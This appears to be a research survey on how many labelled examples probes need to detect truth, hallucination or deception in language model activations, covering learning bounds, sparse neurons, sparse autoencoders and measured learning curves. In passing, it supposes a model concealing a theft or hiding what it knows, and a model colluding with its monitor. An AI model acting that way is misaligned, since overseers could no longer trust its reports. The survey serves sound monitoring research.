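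Ng lists other learners with this property, including unregularised logistic regression and Gaussian discriminant analysis with a full covariance matrix. Any method that first reduces the data to its principal components, the directions in which it varies most, also has the property if it doesn't rescale the inputs first. So does the difference-of-means probe, since rotating the activations rotates the difference between the means by the same amount and leaves the score unchanged. Several of the most common probes therefore do no better when the relevant direction lines up with a few neurons.

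In simulations, Ng trained logistic regression with L1 and with L2 regularization on 100 examples and increased the number of inputs to 1,000. When only one input was relevant, L1's error rate stayed very low, while L2's rapidly approached 50%, the rate of random guessing. With many inputs, L1 also did clearly better when three were relevant, and when all were relevant but each mattered half as much as the one before.

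The result for L2 is a worst case, and a dense probe may do much better on real activations. Support vector machines look for the boundary with the widest margin between two classes. Ng notes that their performance depends on the margin relative to the diameter of the data, which is the largest distance between any two data points. Irrelevant features increase the diameter without changing the margin. If truth accounts for much of the variation in a model's activations, the margin may be large enough for a dense probe to learn from far fewer than n examples.

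#### Winnow

Littlestone's Winnow algorithm achieves a similar saving without a penalty. It works with inputs that are either on or off, and its simplest version learns rules of the form "true if any of these k inputs is on". Every weight starts at 1. Winnow predicts "true" if the weights of the inputs that are on add up to more than a threshold, which Littlestone sets at n/2 in one version. It changes the weights only after a mistake:

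- If it predicted "false" and the answer was "true", it doubles the weight of every input that was on.
- If it predicted "true" and the answer was "false", it sets those weights to zero.

With this threshold, Winnow makes at most 2k log₂ n + 2 mistakes. A relevant input never loses its weight, because all the relevant inputs are off whenever the answer is "false". Each doubling step must double the weight of at least one relevant input, and no weight can grow beyond n, so there are at most k log₂ n doubling steps. The total weight starts at n. Each doubling step adds at most n/2 to it and each zeroing step removes at least n/2, so there are at most two more zeroing steps than doubling steps.

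For ten neurons out of 2.3 million, the limit is 424 mistakes. Littlestone also proved that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. An opponent who chooses the prompts could force any deterministic learner to make at least 170 mistakes on rules of this kind. He compares Winnow with the perceptron, an older algorithm that adds to or subtracts from its weights instead of multiplying them. He cites experiments in which the perceptron's mistakes grew in proportion to the number of irrelevant inputs.

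Winnow's guarantee holds for prompts in any order, even if they aren't independent, but it requires correct labels and neurons that the researcher can treat as on or off. A rule that depended on the exact size of an activation would need a different algorithm.

#### One-bit compressed sensing

Compressed sensing is the study of how to recover a sparse vector from a small number of measurements. In one-bit compressed sensing, each measurement records only whether a weighted sum is positive or negative. Recovering w from true/false labels is much the same problem if each label is the sign of w · h and most entries of w are zero.

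Plan and Vershynin (2012), in *Robust 1-bit compressed sensing and sparse logistic regression*, proved that the number of labels needed to estimate w is at most proportional to s log(2n/s), where n is the number of neurons searched and s is the number with nonzero weights. If s is ten, searching all 80 layers instead of one multiplies n by 80 but increases this quantity by only about half. The bound also depends on the desired accuracy and a constant the theorem doesn't specify, so it shows how the requirement grows but not exactly how many labels are needed.

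Their method chooses a vector of weights that agrees with the labels as strongly as possible, subject to limits on its length and on the sum of its entries' absolute values. Without the second limit, and with equal numbers of true and false prompts, the solution would point in the same direction as the difference of means, one of the simplest probes. The second limit sets the smaller entries to zero, so a researcher can get a sparse learner with a small change to that probe.

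The weights don't have to be exactly zero outside a small set. In *One-bit compressed sensing by linear programming*, Plan and Vershynin (2011) define effective sparsity as (Σ|wᵢ|)²/Σwᵢ². A thousand equal weights have an effective sparsity of 1,000, but if the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, it is never more than 3, even though no weight is zero. Their linear program also works for these approximately sparse vectors, though the number of labels it needs grows slightly faster, with s log²(n/s).

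Both results assume normally distributed activations, and the basic versions also assume that the neurons vary independently. When neurons are correlated, the 2012 paper's bound is multiplied by the condition number of their covariance matrix, which is the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest. If two neurons always had identical activations, the condition number would be infinite and the bound would give no guarantee. This would matter to someone trying to identify which neuron the model uses, but a discriminator could use either one and give the same answers.

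The 2011 paper has a similar example with inputs that are always +1 or −1. One rule takes the sign of the first input. Another takes the sign of the first input plus half the second. Adding half the second input never changes the sign, so the two rules always agree, and no number of labels can distinguish them. They could disagree if later inputs took other values, such as 0.2 for the first and −1 for the second.

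### Does fine-tuning every weight favour sparse solutions?

For a full-weight discriminator with 70 billion weights of 16 bits each, the bound is more than 15 trillion labels, too large to be useful as an estimate. How much data fine-tuning actually needs depends on which solutions it tends to find.

Ng's list of rotation-invariant learners includes multilayer neural networks trained by backpropagation, provided their initial weights have no preferred direction. Weights drawn independently from the same normal distribution centred on zero, for example, meet this condition. An MLP probe initialised this way and trained on frozen activations is therefore rotation-invariant, so the number of training examples it needs in the worst case grows with n, even if it could easily represent the sparse answer.

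Ng's lower bound for rotation-invariant learners doesn't apply to the neurons inside a fine-tuned copy of a language model, because fine-tuning isn't rotation-invariant. It starts from weights that earlier training has already shaped. The neurons also apply their functions to one coordinate at a time, so rotating a layer's activations would change what the rest of the network computes.

Even if the knowledge sits in a few neurons, fine-tuning won't necessarily learn a sparse solution. Its usual loss doesn't reward relying on few neurons, and a training step can adjust weights throughout the network. Pre-training may still make some sparse solutions easy to reach, for instance if a neuron that already tracks truth has a strong connection to later layers. But it might just as easily favour solutions that make small changes to many neurons. Neither Ng's theorem nor the results on sparse learners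 establish which of these happens, so they don't justify assuming that a full-weight discriminator needs only 3,800 labels.

Fine-tuning could also need few labels for a reason unrelated to sparse neurons. The bound depends on the number of candidate classifiers, which stays low when only a few parameters are adjustable, wherever they are in the model. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of a performance gap. Because the parameters were chosen at random, no information from the labels was needed to select them. If 8 bits were enough for each parameter, the bound would be about 1,200 labels for 10 parameters and 11,000 for 100.

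*Bits That Count* reports that even less data was enough in many cases, with a few bits of information from a single example unlocking a large part of a model's maximum performance. Both results concern capabilities the model already had. They make it plausible that a full-weight discriminator could quickly learn to report something the model already computes, but they don't show that the information sits in a few neurons.

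### Assumptions behind the estimate

The estimate assumes that a few neurons are enough to classify every prompt correctly. If it takes 1,000 neurons instead of ten, the bound rises to 286,000 labels. The calculation also works for another list of features, such as particular combinations of neurons, as long as the researcher fixes the list before looking at the labels. Whether language models store facts in so few neurons is an empirical question.

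It also assumes that the labels are correct and that some classifier in the set matches them all. Without that assumption, a different bound applies:

m = (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / (2ε²)

With this many labels, the researcher can be 95% confident that no candidate's true error rate is more than five percentage points above its error rate on the training prompts. Ten neurons would require about 38,000 labels, ten times the earlier figure. The increase comes from dividing by ε² instead of ε. One wrong answer no longer rules out a candidate, so the researcher has to estimate each candidate's error rate accurately enough to compare it with the others.

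More labels can make up for random labelling errors. In Plan and Vershynin's 2012 analysis, the sufficient number of labels is proportional to 1/(p − ½)², where p is the probability that a label is correct. This is about 1.6 times as many labels as with perfect labelling if 10% are wrong, four times as many if 25% are wrong, and 25 times as many if 40% are wrong. Collecting more labels doesn't help with errors that follow a pattern, such as always mistaking a fake diamond for the real one, because the new labels repeat them. By Christiano and colleagues' rule of thumb, the rate of these errors would have to be well below one in 3,800.

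The training prompts also have to be independent and come from the same source as the cases on which people use the discriminator. Putting 100 cities into 38 templates would produce 3,800 statements, but they would contain less information than 3,800 unrelated ones. The guarantee of 5% error covers only new prompts from the same source, so it does not apply when someone trains a discriminator on simple statements about geography and uses it to check whether a model is concealing a theft.

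Finally, the right feature must fit the labels better than any other. If one neuron tracks the diamond, another tracks what a person would believe about it, and both match every label, the learner can pick either and still satisfy the bound. Collecting more than 3,800 labels would not help if the two neurons agree in every labeled episode, but one label from an episode where they differ would be enough to decide between them.

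## Is knowledge held in a few neurons?

The estimate of 3,800 labels assumes that ten neurons are enough to classify every prompt correctly. The claim that a model's knowledge sits in a few neurons could mean that those neurons predict the label, that they store the knowledge, or that changing them changes the model's behavior. The estimate depends only on prediction. If one neuron is on for true statements and off for false ones, a researcher can train a discriminator from few labels, even if the model stores the facts elsewhere and would give the same answers without that neuron. Storage and control matter for deciding whether the discriminator has recovered the model's knowledge, since one sign of knowledge is that the rest of the network uses the information.

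### Sparse probes

A k-sparse probe gives a nonzero weight to at most k neurons, so a researcher can lower k to see how few neurons are enough for prediction. Choosing the neurons is hard because there are too many possible sets to test, and no known algorithm always finds the best one quickly.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes several shortcuts for choosing k neurons. The simplest scores each neuron separately, for instance by how much its average activation differs between positive and negative examples, and keeps the k highest. But the best individual neurons may not make the best group. A model might represent "living female soccer player" with one neuron for living people, one for women and one for soccer. A probe on all three would predict the label well, even though each neuron alone would predict it poorly. Gurnee and colleagues therefore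 started with the neurons whose averages differed most, trained a probe on them together, kept those with the largest weights, and repeated this with fewer and fewer neurons, from 256 down to one. For small k, they also used a slower algorithm that provably finds the best set among the neurons whose averages differed most.

They trained these probes to detect over 100 features of text in seven models from the open Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In early layers, many neurons distinguished the phrase "social security" from other phrases containing either word, but the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. The sum of three of these neurons' activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else in the sample. In middle layers, some neurons seemed to be dedicated to one feature. One was active on French text, and another on the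 word "return" only in code written in Go. On average, larger models needed fewer neurons per feature, although the number hardly changed for parts of speech.

A neuron could predict a feature well without having much effect on the model's output. When Gurnee and colleagues zeroed a neuron that detected French in the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, the model's loss on French text rose by 8%. In the largest model, which has about 524,000, zeroing one such neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%.

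The features they tested did not include whether a statement is true. They also show how a neuron can match the labels while representing something broader. One neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95. F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are titles with the share of titles that are flagged, and a perfect score is 1. On a wider sample of text, titles accounted for less than half of the neuron's activations, and section headings accounted for the rest.

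### Neurons the model relies on

Researchers have since looked for small groups of neurons that a model needs to produce its output. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model's verb agreed in number with its subject. For questions that required the model to work out which state a city is in before naming the state's capital, they found small sets of neurons that represented the intermediate step, and they could change the model's output by changing those neurons.

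Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched for such groups without deciding in advance what they should do. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts, recorded which neurons most influenced each prediction, and grouped the neurons that often appeared together. They then tested each group on new prompts:

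- Setting the group to zero had to change the model's next-token probabilities substantially.
- Keeping the group and setting the other feed-forward neurons in its layers to zero had to leave those probabilities nearly unchanged. They exempted 17 neurons that matter on a large share of prompts.
- Setting the group to zero along with those other neurons had to change the probabilities substantially, which confirms that the layers matter at all.

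One group of six neurons, spread over six layers, makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. Those layers contain 86,016 feed-forward neurons. On most prompts ending in "an", keeping only these six and four of the exempt neurons largely preserved the prediction. Removing any one of the six barely affected the prediction, but removing several damaged it.

Groups of up to 128 neurons explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, and of at least twelve layers on 3.3%. On the remaining prompts, the computation may be spread over many neurons, or the search may have missed the relevant groups. The behaviours that Shilov and colleagues describe include grammar, arithmetic, fixed phrases and copying from earlier text, but not judging whether a statement is true.

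These figures don't translate directly into the number of labels needed to train a discriminator. The tests require a group of neurons to reproduce a layer's effect on all the next-token probabilities, whereas a discriminator only has to get one yes-or-no answer right. A single neuron could be enough for that, even on a prompt where no small group reproduces the layer's effect.

### Superposition

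A neuron that responds to unrelated phrases is what we would expect if the model represents more features than it has neurons. This is called superposition. An invented layer with only two activations can still represent three features if each has its own direction:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, we take the dot product of the activations with its direction. When only A is present, the activations are (1, 0), and the readings are 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C. A threshold at zero gives the right answer for all three. It still works when A and B are both present, since the readings are 0.5 for A and B and −1 for C. But when all three are present, their directions cancel out and every reading is zero, so we can't tell from the readings which features are present.

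Larger layers have room for many more features. Two random directions among 8,192 activations typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.01, so a layer can represent far more than 8,192 features as long as few are present at once. Gurnee and colleagues argue that this suits phrases, because only one can end at any given token. They also suggest that GPT-3 has probably learned about more people than it has neurons (about five million). A feature that often occurs alongside others is harder to store this way. Truth would have to be represented alongside every topic, so it might be a better candidate for dedicated neurons than a little-known person, but this is a conjecture.

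A concept can be a single direction and still involve thousands of neurons. By the measure Plan and Vershynin use, a random direction among 8,192 activations has an effective sparsity of about 2/π × 8,192, or 5,200. A linear probe on all the activations could represent such a concept perfectly, but a ten-neuron probe would capture only a tiny part of it.

A few neurons are more likely to hold a piece of knowledge in the hidden layer of a feed-forward block than in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. Many probes read the residual stream, where Gurnee and colleagues see no reason for features to line up with individual coordinates. In a feed-forward block, the network applies a nonlinear function to each hidden neuron separately, which encourages features to align with neurons during training. In a test on phrases such as "social security", the best individual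 hidden neurons predicted the phrase better than the best random combinations of neurons did.

### Choosing from a dictionary of learned features

If truth is a direction spread over many neurons, a researcher can still make a sparse choice, provided there is a list of directions to choose from. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns such a list. It is a small network that rebuilds a model's activations h from a much larger set of features:

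h ≈ b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Here b is a constant vector, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ is how strongly it is present. Training reduces the error in rebuilding h and, in the common version, also penalises the sum of the fᵢ, so most of them are zero for any given input. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with about 100 features active at a time in each layer.

An SAE needs no labels, so a researcher can fix the list before seeing any, as the bound requires. Suppose each layer of Llama-3.3-70B had a dictionary of 131,072 features, or 16 for each of its 8,192 activations. The width is only an illustration. With 8-bit coefficients, 5% error and 95% confidence as before, the bound gives:

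| What the discriminator may use | Bits | Labels that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| One feature from one layer | 25 | about 410 |
| Ten features from one layer | 228 | about 3,200 |
| Ten features from any of the 80 layers | 291 | about 4,100 |
| All 8,192 activations of one layer | 65,536 | about 909,000 |

A probe on ten learned features therefore needs about as many labels as a probe on ten neurons, because the bound grows only logarithmically with the dictionary's size. It needs far fewer labels than a probe along an arbitrary direction, but only if the dictionary represents truth with one or a few features. SAEs are trained to reconstruct activations, which doesn't guarantee a feature for the distinction a researcher cares about. Whether SAE probes need fewer labels in practice has to be tested experimentally.

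A sparse autoencoder (SAE) dictionary may also be unnecessary, since Arora and colleagues report that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. Their result concerns the parts of a model needed to produce particular outputs, so it doesn't show that either basis represents truth sparsely.

### Knowledge neurons

The claim that neurons store facts has its own literature. In 2021, Dai and colleagues proposed that a language model's ability to state a given fact depends on a small set of "knowledge neurons". To find them, they measured how much each neuron contributes to the probability of the correct answer. If a neuron's activation is a, and P(z) is the probability of the answer when that activation is set to z, its score is

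a ∫₀¹ P′(αa) dα = P(a) − P(0)

The score is how much probability the answer would lose if the neuron were switched off and everything else stayed the same. The neurons found were checked by setting their activations to zero or doubling them, and measuring the effect on the answer.

*Capability Localization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the method finds the same neurons when a fact is worded differently. GPT-4o rewrote each of 1,000 facts four times, for example changing "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" to "Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is". In the model GPT-J, the method found an average of 15.3 neurons per prompt, and the sets for two wordings of the same fact overlapped by only 37.3%.

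Huang and colleagues also repeated the check with random neurons. Doubling the located neurons raised the probability of the right answer for 85.1% of prompts, while doubling the same number of random neurons raised it for 72.3%. Setting the located neurons to zero lowered the probability for 72.4% of prompts, while setting random ones to zero lowered it for 82.6%. They conclude that individual facts cannot be localised. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) cites another critique, by Niu and colleagues, which questions whether changing knowledge neurons acts on stored knowledge or works through more diffuse mechanisms.

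Huang and colleagues' conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. GPT-J has hundreds of thousands of feed-forward neurons. Two random sets of 15 would almost never share even one, so an overlap of 37.3% is far above chance. The comparison with random neurons measures how often the probability rose or fell, but not by how much. It still shows that the original check can't establish that neurons store knowledge, because random neurons often pass it too.

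Huang and colleagues had more success looking for neurons shared across groups of prompts. They averaged each neuron's scores over hundreds of prompts from one dataset and kept the neurons with unusually high or low averages. When they split a set of school mathematics problems in half and repeated the search on each half in Llama-2-7B, the two sets of neurons overlapped by 96.4%. They found roughly 500 neurons, about 0.14% of the total. In Llama-2-13B, erasing the neurons found with a dataset for classifying emotions reduced accuracy on that dataset from 32.0% to 5.4%, while erasing random neurons did not reduce it. The same test can't show whether the mathematics neurons matter, because both models scored close to zero on the mathematics problems before any neurons were erased.

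Part of the increase in overlap probably comes from averaging, since the score from a single prompt is much noisier than the mean over hundreds of prompts. But the neurons are at least partly specific to the task, since those for mathematics and code overlapped by only about 15%.

This contrast is mildly encouraging for a truth discriminator, which needs to find something that true statements share rather than where the model stores each fact. Huang and colleagues could locate shared properties. But a discriminator that needed 500 neurons would be well beyond the ten in the estimate, and the bound is already about 33,000 labels for 100 neurons.

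### Neurons that predict hallucination

The closest test of the premise so far concerns hallucination, where a model confidently gives a false answer. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) claimed in *H-Neurons* that fewer than 0.1% of a model's feed-forward neurons reliably predict hallucination. They sampled ten answers to each question in TriviaQA, a general-knowledge question set, and kept 1,000 questions that the model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. They measured each neuron's share of its layer's output while the model was writing the key words of its answer. They then trained an L1-penalized logistic regression on these measurements and called the neurons with positive weights H-neurons.

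They tested the classifier on new questions from TriviaQA, questions from web searches (NQ-Open), biomedical questions (BioASQ), and questions about invented things, where any confident answer is a hallucination. For comparison, they trained classifiers on the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The table gives accuracy for two of the six models.

| Model and neurons | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | BioASQ | Invented things |
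|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, H-neurons | 82.7% | 67.2% | 74.3% | 96.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, random | 68.4% | 58.9% | 66.9% | 69.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, H-neurons | 70.1% | 63.3% | 66.0% | 43.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, random | 56.1% | 53.0% | 52.9% | 50.6% |

In Llama-3.3-70B, about 0.001% of neurons were selected, or some 20 out of 2.3 million. That is close to the number the estimate assumes, and 2,000 labelled answers were enough to find them. However, the classifier was wrong on 17% of TriviaQA answers and a third of NQ-Open answers. The bound of 3,800 labels assumes that some ten-neuron classifier makes no mistakes, and nothing here suggests that one exists. Without that assumption, the bound for ten neurons is about 38,000 labels. Comparing H-neurons with random neurons also doesn't show how much accuracy the classifier loses by leaving out all the other neurons.

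A model that gets a question wrong ten times out of ten may not know the right answer, and the neurons could indicate only that it is guessing. Detecting guesses is useful, but it is different from finding a fact that the model knows and doesn't report.

#### Do these neurons cause hallucination?

Gao and colleagues multiplied the activations of H-neurons by factors from 0 to 3. Larger factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading context, abandon correct answers when challenged and comply with harmful requests, although some of these rates rose and fell as the factor increased. They concluded that the neurons drive "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy the user even when that means being untruthful or unsafe.

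Two later papers found that changing the activations of H-neurons had little effect on factual accuracy. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) set H-neurons to zero in three models, and the rate of wrong answers changed by 0.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Cavus and colleagues repeated the search for H-neurons on Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it, MedGemma 4B. Setting nine H-neurons to zero in Gemma lowered its accuracy on TriviaQA from 49.6% to 47.2%. The drop was statistically significant, but if these neurons caused hallucination, switching them off should have raised accuracy. Doubling their activations also lowered accuracy slightly, to 49.0%.

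#### Are they the only such neurons?

Cavus and colleagues confirmed that a few neurons can predict hallucination. Nine neurons in Gemma gave an AUROC of 0.811 on TriviaQA, eight gave 0.974 on BioASQ and four gave 0.628 on NQ-Open. They say some of these results exceed the original ones, but they compare AUROC with accuracy, so the numbers can't be compared directly.

They then tested whether the selected neurons were special. Across the three datasets, 19 of the 22 selected neurons correlated above 0.7 with at least one unselected neuron. When they repeated the selection on resampled data, two runs shared, on average, between 45% and 69% of all the neurons selected in either run. A probe with an L2 penalty, which spreads weight over correlated neurons, ranked few or none of the same neurons at the top.

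This counts against the claim that these particular neurons store the signal. An L1 penalty tends to pick one neuron from a correlated group, and which one it picks can depend on small differences in the data. This doesn't weaken the estimate of how much data is needed, because a discriminator can use any neuron in the group.

#### Do they still work on other subjects?

The estimate is more vulnerable to a change of subject. Vaddi and Vaddi trained classifiers on six kinds of question in five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The average AUROC was 0.783 on the kind of question used in training and 0.563 on the others. Some pairs of subjects did better, such as law and science at about 0.7. But the tasks differed in more than subject. One asked for the sentiment of financial phrases and another for vulnerabilities in code, so a "hallucination" could just be a wrong classification. Some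 test sets were also small, with as few as 26 examples.

Transfer was better when the tasks were more alike. Cavus and colleagues tested every pairing of their three question-answering datasets, and AUROC ranged from 0.626 to 0.868, even though no neuron had been selected on all three. The probe trained on BioASQ ranked TriviaQA answers better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.626, but its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on true and false answers, was 50.2%, about the same as guessing. Its threshold no longer separated true answers from false ones, so using the probe on TriviaQA would require at least some new labels to set another threshold.

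If each subject needed its own ten neurons, building a discriminator for six subjects would take six separate searches. Under the bound's assumptions, that would require about 23,000 labels instead of 3,800, and the researcher would need trustworthy labels in every subject.

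## How many labelled examples do probes on frozen activations need?

In measurements, probes on frozen activations usually need far fewer than 3,800 labelled examples. Some come close to their best score with fewer than 100, while others are still improving at nearly 600. The evidence comes from learning curves, which plot a probe's score against the number of training examples.

### Learning curves for three concepts

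The most detailed curves come from *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026). Each probe reads layer 32 of Google's Gemma-3-27B-IT and detects either high-stakes conversations, replies that could harm a person, or replies that follow the user's instruction. Four other language models wrote the training conversations. Each probe trained on 10 to 590 of them, half from each class, and Checkervarty scored it on 14 test sets containing 6,462 conversations in total.

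The table gives the AUROC averaged over the test sets and the four generating models. In these runs, the generating models' prompt described the kinds of conversation in the test sets.

| Training conversations | High-stakes situations | Harmful replies | Instruction-following |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| 30 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| 80 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| 170 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
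| 350 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| 590 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.84 |

To compare curves that level off at different heights, Checkervarty fitted each one with the formula

A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)^(−k))

A(n) is the AUROC after n examples, L is the floor from which the curve rises, U is the level it approaches, and k sets its steepness. The half-gain size, m, is the number of examples at which the probe has made half of its eventual improvement. The median half-gain size was 22 for both high-stakes situations and harmful replies, and 164 for instruction-following.

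A probe needs more than m examples to get close to its best score. If k is 1, it needs 9m examples to make 90% of the improvement, or about 200 when m is 22. If k is 2, it needs 3m examples.

The individual estimates of m are rough. For a third of the curves that rose at all, the 95% interval spans more than a factor of ten. The order of the concepts is more reliable, since it also held on three smaller models and on real conversations. On the real conversations, the instruction probe's AUROC was 0.18 lower with 80 examples than with 300, the high-stakes probe's was 0.06 lower with 80 than with 590, and the harmful-reply probe's was 0.02 lower with 80 than with 170. The concept and the test set together explained 42–45% of the variation in log m, while the generating model, the probed model and the level of detail in the prompt explained less than 10%.

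The counts don't include the labels Checkervarty used to decide when to stop training. Those came from separate sets of 290 to 1,908 conversations from the same sources as the test sets. A researcher with only 30 labels in total would have to choose the stopping point some other way.

More examples also can't make up for unsuitable ones. When the prompt defined the concept but did not describe the test conversations, the instruction probes averaged 0.71 after 590 examples. With conversations written by Llama-3.3-70B, their score fell from 0.78 at 80 examples to 0.71 at 590. Probes trained on conversations from the test sources reached about 0.98 on all three concepts, so the activations did contain the necessary information.

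### Why variety sets the need

An instruction probe might need more data because each case is harder to learn, or because examples of one kind don't help with others. Each of the six instruction test sets covers a different way the assistant can fail, such as refusing a harmless question or contradicting a document the user supplied. The four high-stakes test sets also vary widely, from chatbot conversations to surgical notes.

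Checkervarty separated the two explanations with a coverage test, which compares three learning curves for each test set. The curves are for probes trained on conversations of the same kind as the test set, on the whole mixture, and on the mixture without that kind. Checkervarty also trained probes on one kind and scored them on the others. The table gives medians for generated conversations, with those for real ones in brackets.

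| Concept | Half-gain size, same kind only | Half-gain size, whole mixture | Share of the gain that remains without that kind | AUROC on the other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 7 (12) | 8 (16) | 95% (95%) | 0.98 (0.87) |
| Harmful replies | 7 (9) | 18 (20) | 90% (76%) | 0.86 (0.75) |
| Instruction-following | 11 (17) | 117 (75) | 67% (51%) | 0.80 (0.59) |

The mixture figures differ from the earlier medians of 22 and 164 because this test used only conversations written from the detailed prompts.

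The concepts need similar amounts of data when the examples are all of one kind. On generated conversations, the half-gain size for instruction-following is about 1.6 times that of the other two concepts, compared with about ten times in the whole mixture. On a logarithmic scale, coverage accounts for 79% of the difference between instruction-following and the other concepts on generated conversations, and 66% on real ones.

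A probe trained only on high-stakes surgical notes can also detect a high-stakes chatbot conversation, so most examples in the mixture help with every test set. Different kinds of instruction-following failure do not overlap in this way. A probe trained on real examples of unjustified refusals performed close to chance on every other kind of instruction failure. It had presumably learned to detect refusals, which does not help it detect a reply that contradicts a document.

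The number of kinds therefore matters only when they can't substitute for one another. With K kinds in equal numbers, the mixture needs between one and K times as many examples as a single kind. Checkervarty estimates the multiplier from T, the AUROC on the other kinds:

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

When T is 1, the kinds are interchangeable and R is 1. When T is 0.5, a probe trained on one kind can only guess on the others, and R is K. For real instruction data, K is 6 and T is 0.59, so R is 5.1, close to the measured median of 4.7. The rule came within a factor of two of the measured multiplier on 12 of 14 test sets of real data and 8 of 13 test sets of generated data. A researcher can calculate R from a labelled training set before seeing any deployment cases. The rule ranks the three concepts correctly but does not predict which test set within a concept will need the most data.

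### Ten examples from each of 41 datasets

Truth probes resemble the instruction probes in this respect. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, trained a logistic probe on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often attract false answers. The probe correctly classified 82% of new answers from TruthfulQA but only 54% of answers from eight other datasets, where guessing would give 50%.

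They then trained probes on 41 datasets covering 14 types of task, and tested them on the same eight datasets, which belong to three other types. Accuracy rose to 69% for logistic regression and 70% for a difference-of-means probe. Asking the model, Llama-2-7B-chat, whether each answer was correct gave 65% accuracy. On Mistral-7B, the difference-of-means probe reached 77%.

Ten examples from each dataset (around 410 labels in total) gave about the same accuracy as 800 from each (up to 32,800 in total). Adding new types of task generally improved accuracy. This fits the coverage test, in which a single kind of conversation had a half-gain size of 7 to 17.

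Besides the 410 labels, Liu and colleagues used another 100 labelled examples from each dataset to choose which attention heads to read, based on their accuracy, so the total was probably closer to 4,500. They labelled answers as factually correct or incorrect without checking whether the model knew the facts. Some of the remaining errors may therefore concern facts the model didn't know, which a probe couldn't recover from its activations with any number of labels.

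### A handful of positive examples

Someone who wants to detect lying may have thousands of honest answers and only a few confirmed lies. Tyagi and Heimersheim simulated this by training probes on one to ten positive examples. They compared balanced training sets with sets containing many more negatives, using 1,750 legitimate emails for spam detection and 340 honest answers for the honesty benchmark.

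For the five best probes, the extra negatives raised AUROC by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty. With false alarms on 1% of negative cases, recall (the share of positive cases caught) rose by 9.3 percentage points on spam and 3.4 on honesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the AUROC gains shrank to 0.000 on spam and 0.007 on honesty.

A difference-of-means probe shows why the benefit is limited. Suppose an activation varies around the mean of each class with variance σ². With n₊ positive and n₋ negative examples, the error in the estimated difference between the means has variance

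σ²(1/n₊ + 1/n₋)

With five examples of each class, this is 0.4σ². Increasing the negatives to 1,750 reduces it to just over 0.2σ², about the same as with ten examples of each class, because the five positives contribute 0.2σ² however many negatives there are. The extra negatives can help more if the probe also uses them to learn which activations vary for reasons unrelated to the label.

The extra negatives helped less when Tyagi and Heimersheim tested the email probes on spam text messages. The negatives raised AUROC by 0.012 but lowered recall by 3.1 points, and with 50 to 150 positives, both measures fell. Thousands of legitimate emails help a probe learn what ordinary emails look like, but not ordinary text messages.

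Another experiment added spam emails that GPT-4o-mini wrote based on the few real ones. Doubling the number of positives this way worked best for the top five probes, raising AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 10.4 points, roughly as much as doubling the real emails. Across all 13 probe designs, tripling worked best on average. Increasing the positives tenfold or twentyfold usually made the results worse, especially when there were very few real emails. Some of the synthetic emails were very similar to one another, so adding more of them brought little variety and may have taught the probes to recognise GPT-4o-mini's style.

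Larger models tended to need fewer positive examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim repeated the spam experiment on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and found the clearest trend with one to ten positives. The trend wasn't perfectly consistent, since on text messages the 1.7-billion-parameter model sometimes did better than the 4-billion one. Spam is a simple concept for a modern language model, so the trend may not hold for deception.

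### Which probes do best with few labels?

A probe may need fewer labels if the model has just been asked the relevant question. Tillman and Mossing (2025) tested this on a version of GPT-4o in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*. After each passage, they added a question, such as whether the passage contained violence, and trained a linear probe on the activations at the last token, just before the model would answer. They compared this prompted probe with an ordinary last-token probe on harassment, violence, film reviews and the correctness of GPT-4o's answers to factual questions.

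Overall, the prompted probe learned from the fewest labels, and its lead over the ordinary probe was largest when labels were scarce. Tillman and Mossing suggest that the question makes the model gather relevant information from earlier tokens and put it at the last one. Labelled examples were less useful in the prompt than as training data for a probe. Adding up to 32 examples to the prompt didn't improve the model's own yes-or-no answers, and tended to make them worse on harassment and violence.

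If a model hides what it knows when asked, the added question could change the activations that a probe for latent knowledge reads. Tillman and Mossing raise a similar concern, that a monitoring prompt could trigger collusion between a model and its monitor. A probe that reads the original activations avoids this risk but may need more labels.

#### Probes on sparse autoencoder features

Under the counting bound, ten SAE features need about 3,200 labels, while a linear probe on all 8,192 activations needs about 909,000. If this difference held in practice, SAE probes should have their biggest advantage when labels are scarce.

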